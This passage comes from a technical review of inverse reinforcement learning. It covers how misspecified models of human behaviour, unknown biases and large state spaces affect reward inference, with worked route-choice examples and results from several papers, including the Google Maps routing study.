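The 2022 claim is right that ambiguity can make a learned reward fail, but wrong if it means that only sufficiently complex rewards have this problem. The two-weight reward on the two-route map has it too. Complex rewards make it harder to state a prior that would solve the problem, which leaves varied environments as the remedy that depends least on the reward being simple. The active-learning experiments did not assume a simple reward, since they gave every state-action pair its own weight, but their largest environment was a maze with 49 squares.

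## When the model of the expert is wrong

The results on ambiguity assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a reward into behaviour. Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and how the expert acts, and it can reverse an inference. Suppose a barrier closed the muddy route on nine of the ten days without the observer knowing, and the walker took that route on the one day when both were open. The observer would infer that the walker prefers the other route, although the walker's only choice between the two suggests a preference for the muddy one.

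The table compares the conclusions of two Bayesian learners that both use α = 1 and the same three candidate rewards as before. One treats the expert's choices on all ten days as free, and the other accounts for the barrier.

| Costs (w1, w2) | Posterior, barrier unknown | Posterior, barrier known |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.0001 | 0.70 |
| (1, 3) | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| (1, 5) | 0.66 | 0.05 |

More records do not help. If the barrier is up nine days in ten, a learner that doesn't know about it becomes almost certain of (1, 5) after watching for a thousand days, even though the walker goes through the mud whenever possible. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this kind of error, in which the learner is wrong about which options the person had. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* describes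 the consequences as catastrophic in some cases.

The learner's model of the expert can be wrong in many other ways. People overestimate their control over random events, give too much weight to the near future and misjudge how objects move. Skalse and Abate note that data from real people differ detectably from data generated with the standard behavioural models.

### Inferring the planner along with the reward

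A natural remedy is to infer the behavioural model from the same data as the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour and a preference for simple explanations are not enough to do this. They call the behavioural model a planner, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), so it contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The learner knows the agent's complete policy π and looks for pairs of planner and reward with p(R) = π.

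Many pairs fit. If the walker always takes route B, for example, all of these do:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | A step costs 1 and mud costs 3 more |
| Takes the worst route | A step earns 1 and mud earns 3 more |
| Takes route B whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker does, 0 for anything else |

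A robot that maximised the reward in the second row would take the walker through the mud. Watching the walker after the landslide would not expose the mistake, because with route B at six steps, the rational walker who dislikes mud and the anti-rational walker who loves it both switch to route A. Varied environments can resolve much of the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is known, but they cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

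Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether Occam's razor can. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Their argument has three steps:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes only one short extra instruction. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
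2. A program that produces the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce the pairs in the last two rows. These degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes two minus signs. The true pair and its negation are therefore almost equally complex.

"Much simpler" and "almost equally" hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. The argument assumes a language in which these operations are short, which is reasonable but excludes some contrived languages. A prior that gives shorter programs higher probability might still make the true pair more probable than its negation by a modest factor. More data could not increase that factor, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

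Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal support, that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, but the theorem does not prove this. They argue that a realistic account of human bias has to include many numerical details. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple rule for separating preferences from mistakes. If the conjecture is false, simplicity could rule out the degenerate pairs, but the negated pair would remain.

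The theorem applies to a learner that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity, so it does not show that IRL must fail. Every method described so far also assumes a particular planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such added assumptions normative, because a learner cannot get them from observation alone. For instance, assuming that people are at least roughly rational excludes the anti-rational walker. People often agree about what somebody else wants, which suggests that they share assumptions of this kind.

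The agent's internal reasoning is another possible source of information. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may want to lose to him because she likes him. If she called because she estimated from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she called because she judged from Bob's confidence that she would probably lose, she wants him to win. Her action is the same in both cases, so they can be distinguished only by her reasoning. But using that reasoning requires knowing what each step represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a few lines of labelled code.

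### Which errors are harmless?

If a designer fixes the behavioural model in advance, the model will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the rule that the expert really follows. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that satisfies

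f(learned reward) = g(true reward)

The model f is robust to misspecification with g if the learned reward and the true reward are equivalent whenever they satisfy this equation. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that the learned reward is equivalent to the true one when f is correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. Under the stricter one, the rewards must rank all policies in the same order. Under the looser one, they only need to have the same optimal policies.

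| Assumed model | Harmless errors, same ranking | Harmless errors, same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, using every optimal action | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong value of α | Any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on entropy | No simple description |

The optimality model tolerates no deviation because the learner assumes that the expert takes every optimal action and no others. If the expert takes a suboptimal action or omits an optimal one, the learned reward has the wrong optimal policies.

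A wrong α preserves a Boltzmann learner's ranking of routes in the original environment, because it multiplies every difference between Q-values by the same number, but it can change the ranking in a new environment. Suppose the learner knows that a step costs 1. If 90% of the expert's choices are route B, the learner infers that w2 is 4.2 with α = 1 and 6.4 with α = 0.5. Route B, the dry detour, is better on the original map under both values. If the detour grows to seven steps, the muddy route becomes better when w2 is 4.2, but the detour is still better when w2 is 6.4.

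The looser standard allows much larger errors. Suppose a walker with three routes takes the best one on 80% of days and each of the others on 10%, no matter how bad each one is. A Boltzmann learner correctly identifies the best route but assigns the other two equal rewards. Their true rewards may be far apart, and the error matters if the best route closes.

A maximum-entropy expert can violate even the looser standard. If route A is worth −4.5 and route B has three lanes, each worth −5, this expert takes route B 65% of the time because it has more lanes to choose from. A Boltzmann learner would wrongly conclude that route B is better.

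### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate also proved in 2023 that none of the usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities under either standard. But a learned reward would fail both standards if it got even one very close decision wrong, so the result leaves open whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures the difference between rewards with STARC distances, where 0 means that two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. The paper first considers an expert whose policy stays within a distance δ of the assumed one. The learned reward is guaranteed to be within ε of the true reward if and only if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart. Otherwise,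 a small change in behaviour could lead the learner to infer a very different reward.

Neither the Boltzmann model nor the maximum-entropy model meets this condition for any ε below 1, however small δ is. The same is true of every model in which policies change smoothly with the reward. In the two-route example, a Boltzmann walker with α = 1 takes route B on 50.25% of days if it is better by 0.01, and on 49.75% if it is worse by 0.01. The behaviour is nearly identical, but the rewards rank the routes in opposite orders, so their distance is 1. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not help, because large shaping terms can make up the size without affecting behaviour.

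This example depends on an expert who hardly cares which route to take. For a walker with a clear preference, a small error does much less harm. If an unmodelled habit lowers route B's share from 90% to 89%, its inferred advantage falls from 2.20 to 2.09. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every reward, but it does not show how often large errors occur.

The paper's results on a wrong discount factor are harder to dismiss, because they do not depend on an indifferent expert. If the assumed factor differs at all from the true one, no guarantee is possible that the error in the learned reward will be below 0.5. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, so an error of that size can mean that the learned reward is almost unrelated to the true one. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. The discounting result applies to every environment except those where actions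 do not affect what happens next.

The cause is the same as in transfer. Two rewards can both fit the behaviour under one discount factor and still be a distance of 1 apart under the other, so any single reward is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.9 can gain some reward now in exchange for losing 100 one step later, and accepts half the time. The gain must be worth 90. A learner that knows the size of the loss but assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a gain of 95. If the expert's other decisions involve differences of one or two points, this error of 5 is larger than any of them, and it grows with the size of the loss. Published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, so errors of this size are likely in practice.

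These are worst cases too. A designer can rule them out by restricting the rewards the learner considers, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. If only one transition had a non-zero reward, for instance, the discount factor would not affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong discount factor would do no harm.

### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure its error as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones.

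Hong and colleagues first prove that in any environment with continuous actions, such as steering angles, and for any set of demonstrations, some human policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one but leads to a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof changes the human's probabilities only at the demonstrated actions. A spike in probability a millionth of a degree wide hardly affects overall behaviour, but every demonstrated action can fall within one. Hong and colleagues consider this case too contrived to matter in practice.

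Their positive result assumes that a single set of parameters fits the data best, and that the policies are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the true and assumed policies

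The divergence is averaged over the states the human visits, under the true reward. The sharp curvature keeps the error small because a slight change in a sharply curved function can move its peak only slightly.

In the two-route example, suppose the learner knows that each step carries a penalty of 1 and that w2 lies between 0 and 6. The curvature is then at least 0.018. If the true w2 is 4.2 but the walker slightly underrates the dry route and takes it on 89% of days, the formula allows an error in w2 of up to 0.25, and the actual error is 0.11. If the step penalty is also unknown, raising w1 by 1 and w2 by 2 does not change the walker's behaviour. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the formula no longer limits the error.

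Hong and colleagues disagree with Skalse and Abate mostly because their assumptions differ. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside by assuming a unique best fit, while Skalse and Abate's examples use rewards that behaviour cannot separate. Hong and colleagues also average over the demonstrations and measure the model's error only at the true reward, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* also criticises Hong and colleagues' positive result because the distance between parameters can be small for rewards with opposite rankings, and because it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

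Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their bound is 400. A model in which the human picks among the four actions at random has a divergence of at most 1.39, so the bound doesn't show that a model with the wrong discount factor is any better than that.

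Their experiments are more encouraging. In three grid environments, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal of unknown value. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction, and the simulated humans either underestimated that chance or were too short-sighted. In a continuous lunar-landing game, the unknown parameter was the landing pad's position, and the simulated pilots either misjudged their engines or had not finished learning to fly. In every test, a smaller error in the human model went with a smaller error in the inferred reward, and slight modelling errors never led to a terrible reward.

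Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a single policy to imitate all ten, then gradually shifted the learner's model from a near-optimal pilot to this human policy. The learner inferred the pad's position more accurately as its model approached the human policy.

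Each of these rewards had only one unknown parameter, which is the easiest case for the theorem because there is little room to change a single parameter without changing behaviour. A reward with hundreds of parameters is likely to have directions in which the curvature is close to zero, as the two-route example does with only two. This gives some support to the 2022 claim that IRL fails on complex rewards. Wrong models can ruin the inference of simple rewards too, but the known conditions for keeping the damage in proportion become harder to meet as the reward gains parameters.

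### Modelling human bias

Some researchers have tried to improve the standard models by building in particular biases, such as a preference for immediate rewards that fades with delay, or an aversion to risk. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many biases in simulation, where they knew the true reward. They took the equation a rational planner uses to calculate values and changed one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities, for example, produced optimism, pessimism and an illusion of control, while changing the discounting produced several kinds of short-sightedness.

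Chan and colleagues generated 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions each. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. The learner watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and calculated the exact posterior over these candidates. They scored the posterior by its log loss on the true reward, so lower is better.

A learner that wrongly assumed a Boltzmann-rational human sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its prior. In one grid example, a short-sighted human walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

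When the learner had the correct model, biased humans were often more informative than rational ones. Every type of bias improved inference at some strength, except one based on prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains. In the two-route example, suppose the walker looks only two steps ahead, so that both routes seem to take two steps and differ only in the mud. If the walker takes route B on 90% of days, a learner that models the short-sightedness can infer that w2 is 2.2. If the walker considers the whole route, the same choices show only that w2 − 2·w1 is 2.2. A learner that wrongly assumed the short-sighted walker considered the whole route would put w2 at 4.2, given that w1 is 1.

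Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic under one of four possible rewards. The driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The researchers used a sample-based Bayesian learner with an exact model of the driver, and a second method that returns a single reward.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss of the Bayesian learner | Similarity of the single learned reward to the true one | Score when planning with the single learned reward |
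|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.38 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The Bayesian learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead, as its log loss was close to the 1.39 that comes from guessing evenly among four rewards. That driver merged in much the same way under all four, while the short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. In the last column, a reward with a similarity of only 0.35 still produced a fairly good score, which again shows that apprenticeship can work fairly well without accurate reward recovery.

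Nobody has an exact model of a real person's biases. But in many of the random MDPs, a learner that modelled the right type of bias at the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another was better than ignoring short-sightedness. These tests favoured the learner, because each simulated human had only one bias and the designers knew the list of possible biases.

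In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from demonstrations on several similar tasks instead of specifying it. In a later version of their own paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe two assumptions that can make this possible, both normative assumptions of the kind their theorem requires. One is that the learner has examples for training its planner directly. The other is that the human is close to noisily rational, so the learner can start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour.

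A flexible model of the human removes one source of error but introduces others. Chan and colleagues report that learning the human's bias was only slightly better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and that Shah and colleagues blamed the neural network planner, which was less reliable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues add that Shah and colleagues found biases difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

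### Experts who are still learning

All of these models assume that the expert's behaviour follows a fixed rule. But someone trying out film genres or learning a new job behaves differently from week to week. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from watching such a person. The person sees the reward of each action, while the observer sees only the actions.

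They first assume only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always acting optimally, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that it is the person's latest action. When there is a single state and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions exceeds the person's by at most 1.

The observer cannot learn anything else with certainty. A person who always chooses the same film genre might like all genres equally or dislike all the others. Both rewards are consistent with perfect learning, so any estimate is badly wrong for at least one of them, and more observation does not reduce the error.

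The observer can infer rewards more accurately if the person makes Boltzmann-style choices based on estimates that gradually become accurate. The observer counts how often the person takes each action and converts the logarithms of these frequencies to rewards. If the person's total estimation error over T steps grows like √T, the observer's average error shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The early, ill-informed choices stay in the counts, but their influence fades. The error bound is looser when some actions are rare, and the observer must know how random the person's choices are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results but do not test them experimentally.

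### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimal policy, not a model of how experts make mistakes. The method keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

Suppose the walker's mistakes lose at most 0.1 a day on average, in the same units as the penalties. If route B is better, taking route A one day in ten loses a tenth of B's advantage, so that advantage is at most 1. If route A is better, the walker is mistaken nine days in ten, so A's advantage is at most 0.11. The value of w2 − 2·w1 therefore lies between −0.11 and 1. This calculation doesn't require any assumption about the probability of a mistake.

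Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can come close to the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. This works when the demonstrators have different strengths, so that for every seriously wrong reward at least one of them would exceed the limit.

They tested this on 20×20 grids with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one experiment, each successive demonstrator knew about one more portal, so the last was optimal. In another, each knew about only one portal. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps; this loss should be zero.

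| Demonstrators | Kim and colleagues, 1 demonstrator | Kim and colleagues, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second experiment, only one of the 20 demonstrators knows about any given portal, and the other 19 walk past it. A maximum-entropy learner fits their combined behaviour, so it tends to treat the common mistake as a preference. Kim and colleagues' method applies each demonstrator's limit separately, so the behaviour of the 19 does not override the evidence from the one who knows about the portal. Kim and colleagues also report an improvement over maximum entropy when training a small language model to use arithmetic tools, with five demonstrators who each knew one tool.

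The method replaces a model of the expert's mistakes with a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose, and that limit can also be wrong. If the walker's true penalties are 1 and 3, the occasional trip through the mud loses 0.1 a day on average. A designer who set the limit at 0.05 would exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking performance on held-out data, but a loose limit leaves more candidate rewards. Their method then picks the one that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy, much as maximum-margin methods do.

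## The cost of large environments

An environment described by 30 yes-or-no variables, such as whether each door in a large building is locked, has 2³⁰ states, or about a billion. IRL in an environment this large takes a lot of computation, because most methods plan again after every change to the reward. It also takes a lot of data, because the learner has to find out what the expert does, and often how the environment works, in many more situations. Some methods reduce the computation needed by using more data, or the reverse.

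### Planning with many variables

Position, speed and other continuous variables have no natural list of values, so planners often divide each one into a grid. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, in the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables whatever the algorithm. To calculate the value of every state to within an error ε, an algorithm needs a number of arithmetic operations that grows at least as fast as

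[1 / ((1 − γ)·ε)]^(2·d_s + d_c)

where d_s is the number of continuous state variables and d_c the number of continuous action variables. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, each further state variable multiplies this figure by 10,000.

Rawat and Rust also write that neural networks break this "curse of dimensionality", because a network can approximate the values with few weights. The 1989 proof covers every algorithm, so their claim can hold only for problems that are easier than the worst case because the values follow a pattern that a network can learn. Many practical problems seem to have such a pattern.

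### Looking only near the demonstrations

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoided planning across the whole environment by comparing each demonstration only with slight variations of itself. They kept the maximum-entropy model, whose expensive part is Z, the sum over all possible trajectories. Levine and Koltun approximated the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function, for which Z has a simple formula. The log-likelihood of the demonstration is then

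L ≈ ½·gᵀH⁻¹g + ½·log|−H| + constant

Here g is the vector of slopes of the total reward with respect to each action, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the reward curves. The first term is zero if the demonstration is at a peak of the reward and negative if it is on a slope. The second term is larger for a sharper peak.

For example, suppose a driver takes the same bend three times, turning the wheels by 2, 3 and 4 degrees. The reward for an angle u is −k·(u − m)²/2, where m is the ideal angle and k is the strength of the driver's preference for it. The likelihood is highest at m = 3, the mean of the angles, and k = 1.5, one divided by their variance. A driver whose angles varied less would have a larger k.

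Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a variable number of links. Each link adds an angle and a velocity, so an arm with n links has 2n state variables. The running time grew gradually as they added links, and the learned rewards hardly got worse. Maximum-entropy IRL on a grid could not handle more than two links. Levine and Koltun also recorded people driving a simulated car in three styles, using sixteen 13-second examples. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 for the human, but the learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, compared with 115.3 for the human.

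A local comparison also works when the expert isn't right about everything. A skilled driver, for example, may take every turn perfectly and still choose a slow route across town. But the method ignores any information in the choice of route. No slight change to route B turns it into route A, so the method would get no information about mud from the walker's decision at the fork. It also requires smooth features, a fixed number of steps and actions whose outcomes are certain.

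### Starting from the expert's states

Sampling methods such as guided cost learning do not list every state, but they still have to find the high-reward trajectories. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a tree in which only the leftmost path has a high reward. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm has to try every other path to find out that its reward is low. A tree that branches in two at each of 30 steps has about a billion paths.

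Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in some environments with |A| actions and T steps, standard IRL needs on the order of |A|^T interactions to get within half the optimal value of the expert's performance. They find this odd, since IRL turns the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert into a series of much harder ones. The demonstrations already show which states a good policy visits, but standard methods do not use this information when they plan.

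One remedy is to start the learner in states from the demonstrations. One algorithm works backwards from the last step. It places the learner in states the expert reached at that step and trains a policy for that step alone. It then does the same for the step before, with the learner following the policies already trained for the rest of the run. A second algorithm trains a single policy for all steps, starting each run from an expert state at a random time. In both, the number of interactions per round of training grows like T³·|A|², where T is the number of steps and |A| is the number of actions, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the interactions by eight. In the standard method's worst case, doubling the steps squares the number of interactions.

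However, because the learner practises only from the expert's states, one early mistake can take it to states where it has never practised. If the average training error is ε, the final policy may fall short of the expert by up to ε·T² over T steps, whereas the shortfall of standard IRL grows only in proportion to T. Swamy and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches in FILTER, an algorithm that starts some runs from expert states and others from ordinary starting states.

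The experiments compared FILTER with an improved version of GAIL on three simulated robot tasks, each with 25 demonstrations, and two large mazes for a four-legged robot. FILTER found good policies with significantly fewer interactions on four of the five tasks. Starting from expert states every time worked best in the mazes, where exploration is hard, and doing so half the time worked best for learning to run. The scores measure how well the learner imitates the expert, and the theorems guarantee that it performs about as well as the expert. Neither shows whether the final reward is correct.

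Resets also require an environment that can start from any state. Most simulators allow this, but a physical robot may be hard to put into a particular position mid-movement. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) instead adds the expert's recorded transitions to the stored experience from which the learner trains, so the learner can learn about valuable states before reaching them. This significantly shortened training on standard simulated robots.

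### Removing the planning loop

Some methods avoid repeated planning. IQ-Learn, an imitation method that plays Atari games well, learns Q-values from the demonstrations and then derives a reward from how those values differ between successive states. Swamy and colleagues object that Q-values depend on the environment's transitions as well as the reward, so the learner uses data to learn the transitions and then has to remove their effect to extract the reward. It is also unclear whether the result is consistent when the demonstrations come from several environments with different transitions.

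GenPQR fits a classifier to the expert's actions and then runs a few regressions. It replaces planning with the easier task of evaluating one fixed policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports that, with the number of demonstrations fixed, increasing the number of actions from 5 to 40 cut observations of the reference action from about 6,400 to 800. The mean squared error of the older method, DeepPQR, rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because it learns from transitions under all the actions.

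But GenPQR needs the expert to take every action occasionally. One part of its error bound grows with 1/√p, where p is the probability of the expert's rarest action. If p falls from 10% to 0.1%, this part becomes ten times larger. A very consistent expert therefore makes the reward harder to estimate, so the learner saves computation but needs more demonstrations.

### How many samples the learner needs

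Theoretical work on data requirements is mostly about how many samples a learner needs to estimate the feasible set, meaning all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. The table lists the main results, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in the task, S the number of states, A the number of actions, d the number of features and ε the permitted error.

| Goal | Source of data | Structure assumed | Samples |
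|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Simulator that the learner can start in any state | None | H³S²A/ε² necessary and sufficient |
| Feasible set, accurate where the expert goes | Recorded expert trajectories | None | H³S²/ε² sufficient |
| Feasible set, accurate for every policy | Exploration, with expert advice in each state | None | H⁴S²A/ε² sufficient |
| Feasible set | Exploration and samples of the expert's actions | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | At least about S expert samples |
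| Testing given rewards | Exploration and recorded expert trajectories | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | H³d/ε² expert trajectories and H⁵d²/ε² runs sufficient |

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that doubling the number of states quadruples the data a learner needs, because the learner has to estimate the probability of reaching each state from every combination of state and action. A learner that already knows these probabilities does not need data to estimate them.

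The next two results come from Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Their algorithm for recorded data estimates the transitions and the expert's policy by counting. It then builds every reward that fits by choosing a value for each state and a loss for each action the expert avoids. Finally, it subtracts a penalty from each reward, with larger penalties where there are fewer observations. This keeps a planner from favoring a poorly explored state because a lucky sample made it look good.

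Zhao and colleagues conclude that IRL is, in a certain sense, "not much harder than standard RL". For recorded data, their formula resembles the one for ordinary reinforcement learning, apart from a factor of up to S that comes from handling all the fitting rewards at once. They also prove lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do much better. Inferring rewards therefore requires only moderately more data than reinforcement learning already does. Billion-state problems remain impractical, however, because S² still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

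Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid needing more data as S grows if the environment has enough structure. In a linear MDP, both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, so experience in one state provides information about others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, proved that this structure does not remove the dependence on S when learning the feasible set. Even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner can ask for that action in any state, the number of questions must grow in proportion to S. This dependence comes from having to learn the expert's policy. If the learner already knows the policy in every state, the number of exploratory runs depends on d and H instead of S.

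Lazzati and colleagues therefore changed the goal. Instead of estimating the whole set, their algorithm CATY-IRL takes one reward at a time and estimates how much the expert loses under it:

loss(R) = (best achievable value under R) − (expert's value under R)

The method accepts the reward if the loss is below a chosen threshold. The expert's value is an average over demonstrations, so estimating it does not require seeing the expert in every state.

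For the walker, penalties of (1, 3) give a loss of 0.1 a day and penalties of (1, 1) give a loss of 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 accepts the first reward and rejects the second. Penalties of (0, 1) also give a loss of 0.1, but they lead to the wrong route after the landslide. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same ambiguity as the feasible set. It can check a proposed reward efficiently in a huge environment, but somebody still has to propose the right one and recognise it among the others that pass. They ran no experiments, and they call the assumptions of linear MDPs too strong for most real applications.

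### Routing in Google Maps

The worst-case results don't rule out success in environments with favourable structure, such as road networks. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes what was, as far as the researchers knew, the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. Its MDP has 200 million states, one for each road segment, and the actions are the permitted moves from one segment to the next. The demonstrations were 110 million trips that people made with the app's navigation on, with another 10 million for validation. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 segments.

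The method combined two kinds of reward model. A neural network with 144,000 parameters used features such as predicted travel time, distance, road type and surface. A second model gave every connection between segments its own parameter, which brought the total to about 360 million. A penalty kept most of the second model's parameters at or near zero unless the data supported another value.

The training algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), assumes that drivers consider many alternatives for the next H steps and simply take the best route after that. For each recorded trip, it works as follows:

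1. Find the best route to the destination from every segment with Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast standard method for shortest paths.
2. Starting from the values of these routes, apply the equations of soft value iteration H times.
3. Simulate a driver who follows the resulting random policy for H steps and the best route afterwards.
4. Adjust the reward to bring the simulated driver closer to the real one.

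With H = 0, RHIP becomes a version of maximum margin planning. With H = 1, it uses the Boltzmann model, and with unlimited H, it uses the maximum-entropy model. With H = 10, it gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby options and roughly estimating the rest.

A finite H also avoids a fault in the maximum-entropy model. If every junction offers two onward roads, each with a penalty of c, adding a step doubles the number of possible routes but multiplies the weight of each one by e⁻ᶜ. When c is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the extra routes outweigh the penalty, so the total weight of all routes becomes infinite and the modelled driver never arrives. In the study, maximum-entropy training became unstable when penalties got close to zero.

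To fit the problem into memory, the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. They also compressed the graph by merging and splitting nodes. Merging joins a segment that has only one exit to the segment after it. Splitting replaces a junction that has many exits with several that have fewer, so the graph can be stored in a narrower table. On a test region, the two methods together cut the number of nodes from 124,402 to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times faster, with almost no effect on accuracy. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many machines.

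The main measure was how often the predicted route matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, the match rose from 42.8% for the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% for RHIP. This is the 16% improvement that Rawat and Rust report, so it is a relative gain, and half of the trips still did not match exactly. The gain of 24% was for mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities. Results for cars in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

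| Reward | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% |
| RHIP, one number per connection | 49.3% |
| RHIP, neural network and one number per connection | 50.3% |

The choice of algorithm mattered much less. With the same combined reward, maximum entropy reached 50.1%.

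The road network is large, but its 200 million states are fewer than 28 yes-or-no variables would produce. It is also an unusually easy environment for its size, because the learner has the map, each turn always leads to the same place, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route quickly. If the transitions were unknown or the outcomes were random, the first step of RHIP would itself be a difficult learning problem.

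The recovered preferences are also simpler than the number of parameters suggests. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large bonus for that segment, which cancelled the error. This correction is useful, but it reflects a mistake in the map rather than what drivers value, and it doesn't apply to new roads. When the researchers applied one region's reward in another, accuracy fell, which they attribute to local preferences.

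The study does show one useful kind of transfer, since the same reward works for every destination. A table of the best action for each pair of location and destination would need about 200 million times as many entries. However, the validation trips came from the same two weeks as the training trips, so the study did not test the reward after a change to the roads. Drivers with navigation switched on also see a suggested route, so some of their choices may reflect the app's earlier advice. The researchers expect the learned reward to partly misrepresent what drivers want.

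### Driving in traffic

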